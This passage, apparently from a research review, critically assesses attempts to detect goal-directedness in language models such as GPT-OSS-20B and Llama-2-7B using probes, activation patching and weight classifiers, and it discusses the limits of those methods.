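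The researchers then checked the model's moves against the decoded map instead of the real grid. On average, 82.5% of all moves were correct on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. They take this as evidence that many errors come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. If the decoded map accurately showed the model's beliefs, the model's moves should fit the map better than they fit the real grid. Instead, they fit the real grid better, at about 87% on average. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that looked like mistakes on the decoded map were correct in the real grid, whereas the map accounted for only 48.3% of the real mistakes. On the largest grids, the two figures were about equal. Many of the disagreements may therefore be probe errors.

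Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking one square for the goal and one for the agent discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did. However, with more candidates, a move is more likely to suit at least one of them, so the fit would improve somewhat even if the extra candidates were meaningless.

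They also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves. The best probe predicted the first move 66.5% of the time from activations recorded just after the model finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% from those recorded just before it started. Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting all of the first five moves correctly, with a success rate of 7.3%. Uniform guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because a route through a grid often repeats the same move.

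A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, the researchers took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and inserted them into the original run. Replacing activations at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at all layers at once did, at least for the activations for the grid or those just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid, so the experiment doesn't reveal where, or in what form, the model represents its goal.

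### Probes for goals

Xu and Rivera made an earlier and more ambitious attempt to measure goal-directedness from a language model's activations. They trained a classifier to distinguish sparsely trained versions of Llama-2-7B from densely trained ones. It placed models trained on ten random tokens per text between those trained on one token and those trained on all of them, so it did more than recognise the two kinds of model in its training data.

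Ordinary pre-training gives a language model feedback on every token, and they speculate that such a dense signal might produce a capable system that isn't very goal-directed. Later reinforcement learning with sparse rewards might change that, so a classifier that could detect the difference would be valuable.

But their "sparse" and "dense" training signals are more similar than their names imply. If the training process picks one token at random from each text, its error averaged over many picks equals the average error over all the tokens. Both versions of Llama then learn to make the same predictions, but the sparse version gets noisier feedback. In a maze, by contrast, a sparse reward gives no credit for intermediate steps, so it favours policies that plan further ahead.

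The weights changed during fine-tuning but stayed fixed while the classifier read the activations. A high score would mean that a model resembles those with sparse training. It wouldn't show that any goal predicts the model's behaviour well, as MEG requires, or that the model would adapt if its actions had different effects. The connection with the agents-and-devices test is closer in principle, but both hypotheses in the Llama experiment are about training signals, and neither describes a device.

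Rajcic and Søgaard object to any attempt to find goals in internal states, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and one system might have several. A probe that detects one mechanism could miss the others. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance.

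They conclude that networks don't directly encode goals. The result is a useful warning about reading raw weights, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. The weights fully determine what a network does, so a researcher could identify its task by running it on examples from both tasks, unless the same network happened to solve both. The weights probably contained the information in a form that the classifiers couldn't use. They also didn't examine activations, which Xu and Rivera used with some success, as did Arghal and colleagues.

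Their other objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might learn to look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. A probe would then find "yellow", although an onlooker would say that the mouse wants cheese. The same problem applies to GPT-OSS-20B. The probe finds the approximate position of the goal square, but a system that merely described the grid would need that information too, so finding it doesn't show that the model is pursuing the goal.

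Moving the cheese to a blue square would distinguish between the mouse's two possible goals. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this general kind for systems such as language models. The tests use interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. For GPT-OSS-20B, one could first find an internal change that stops the model from going after the useless key, then check whether the model with that change still fetches a key when a door blocks its way.
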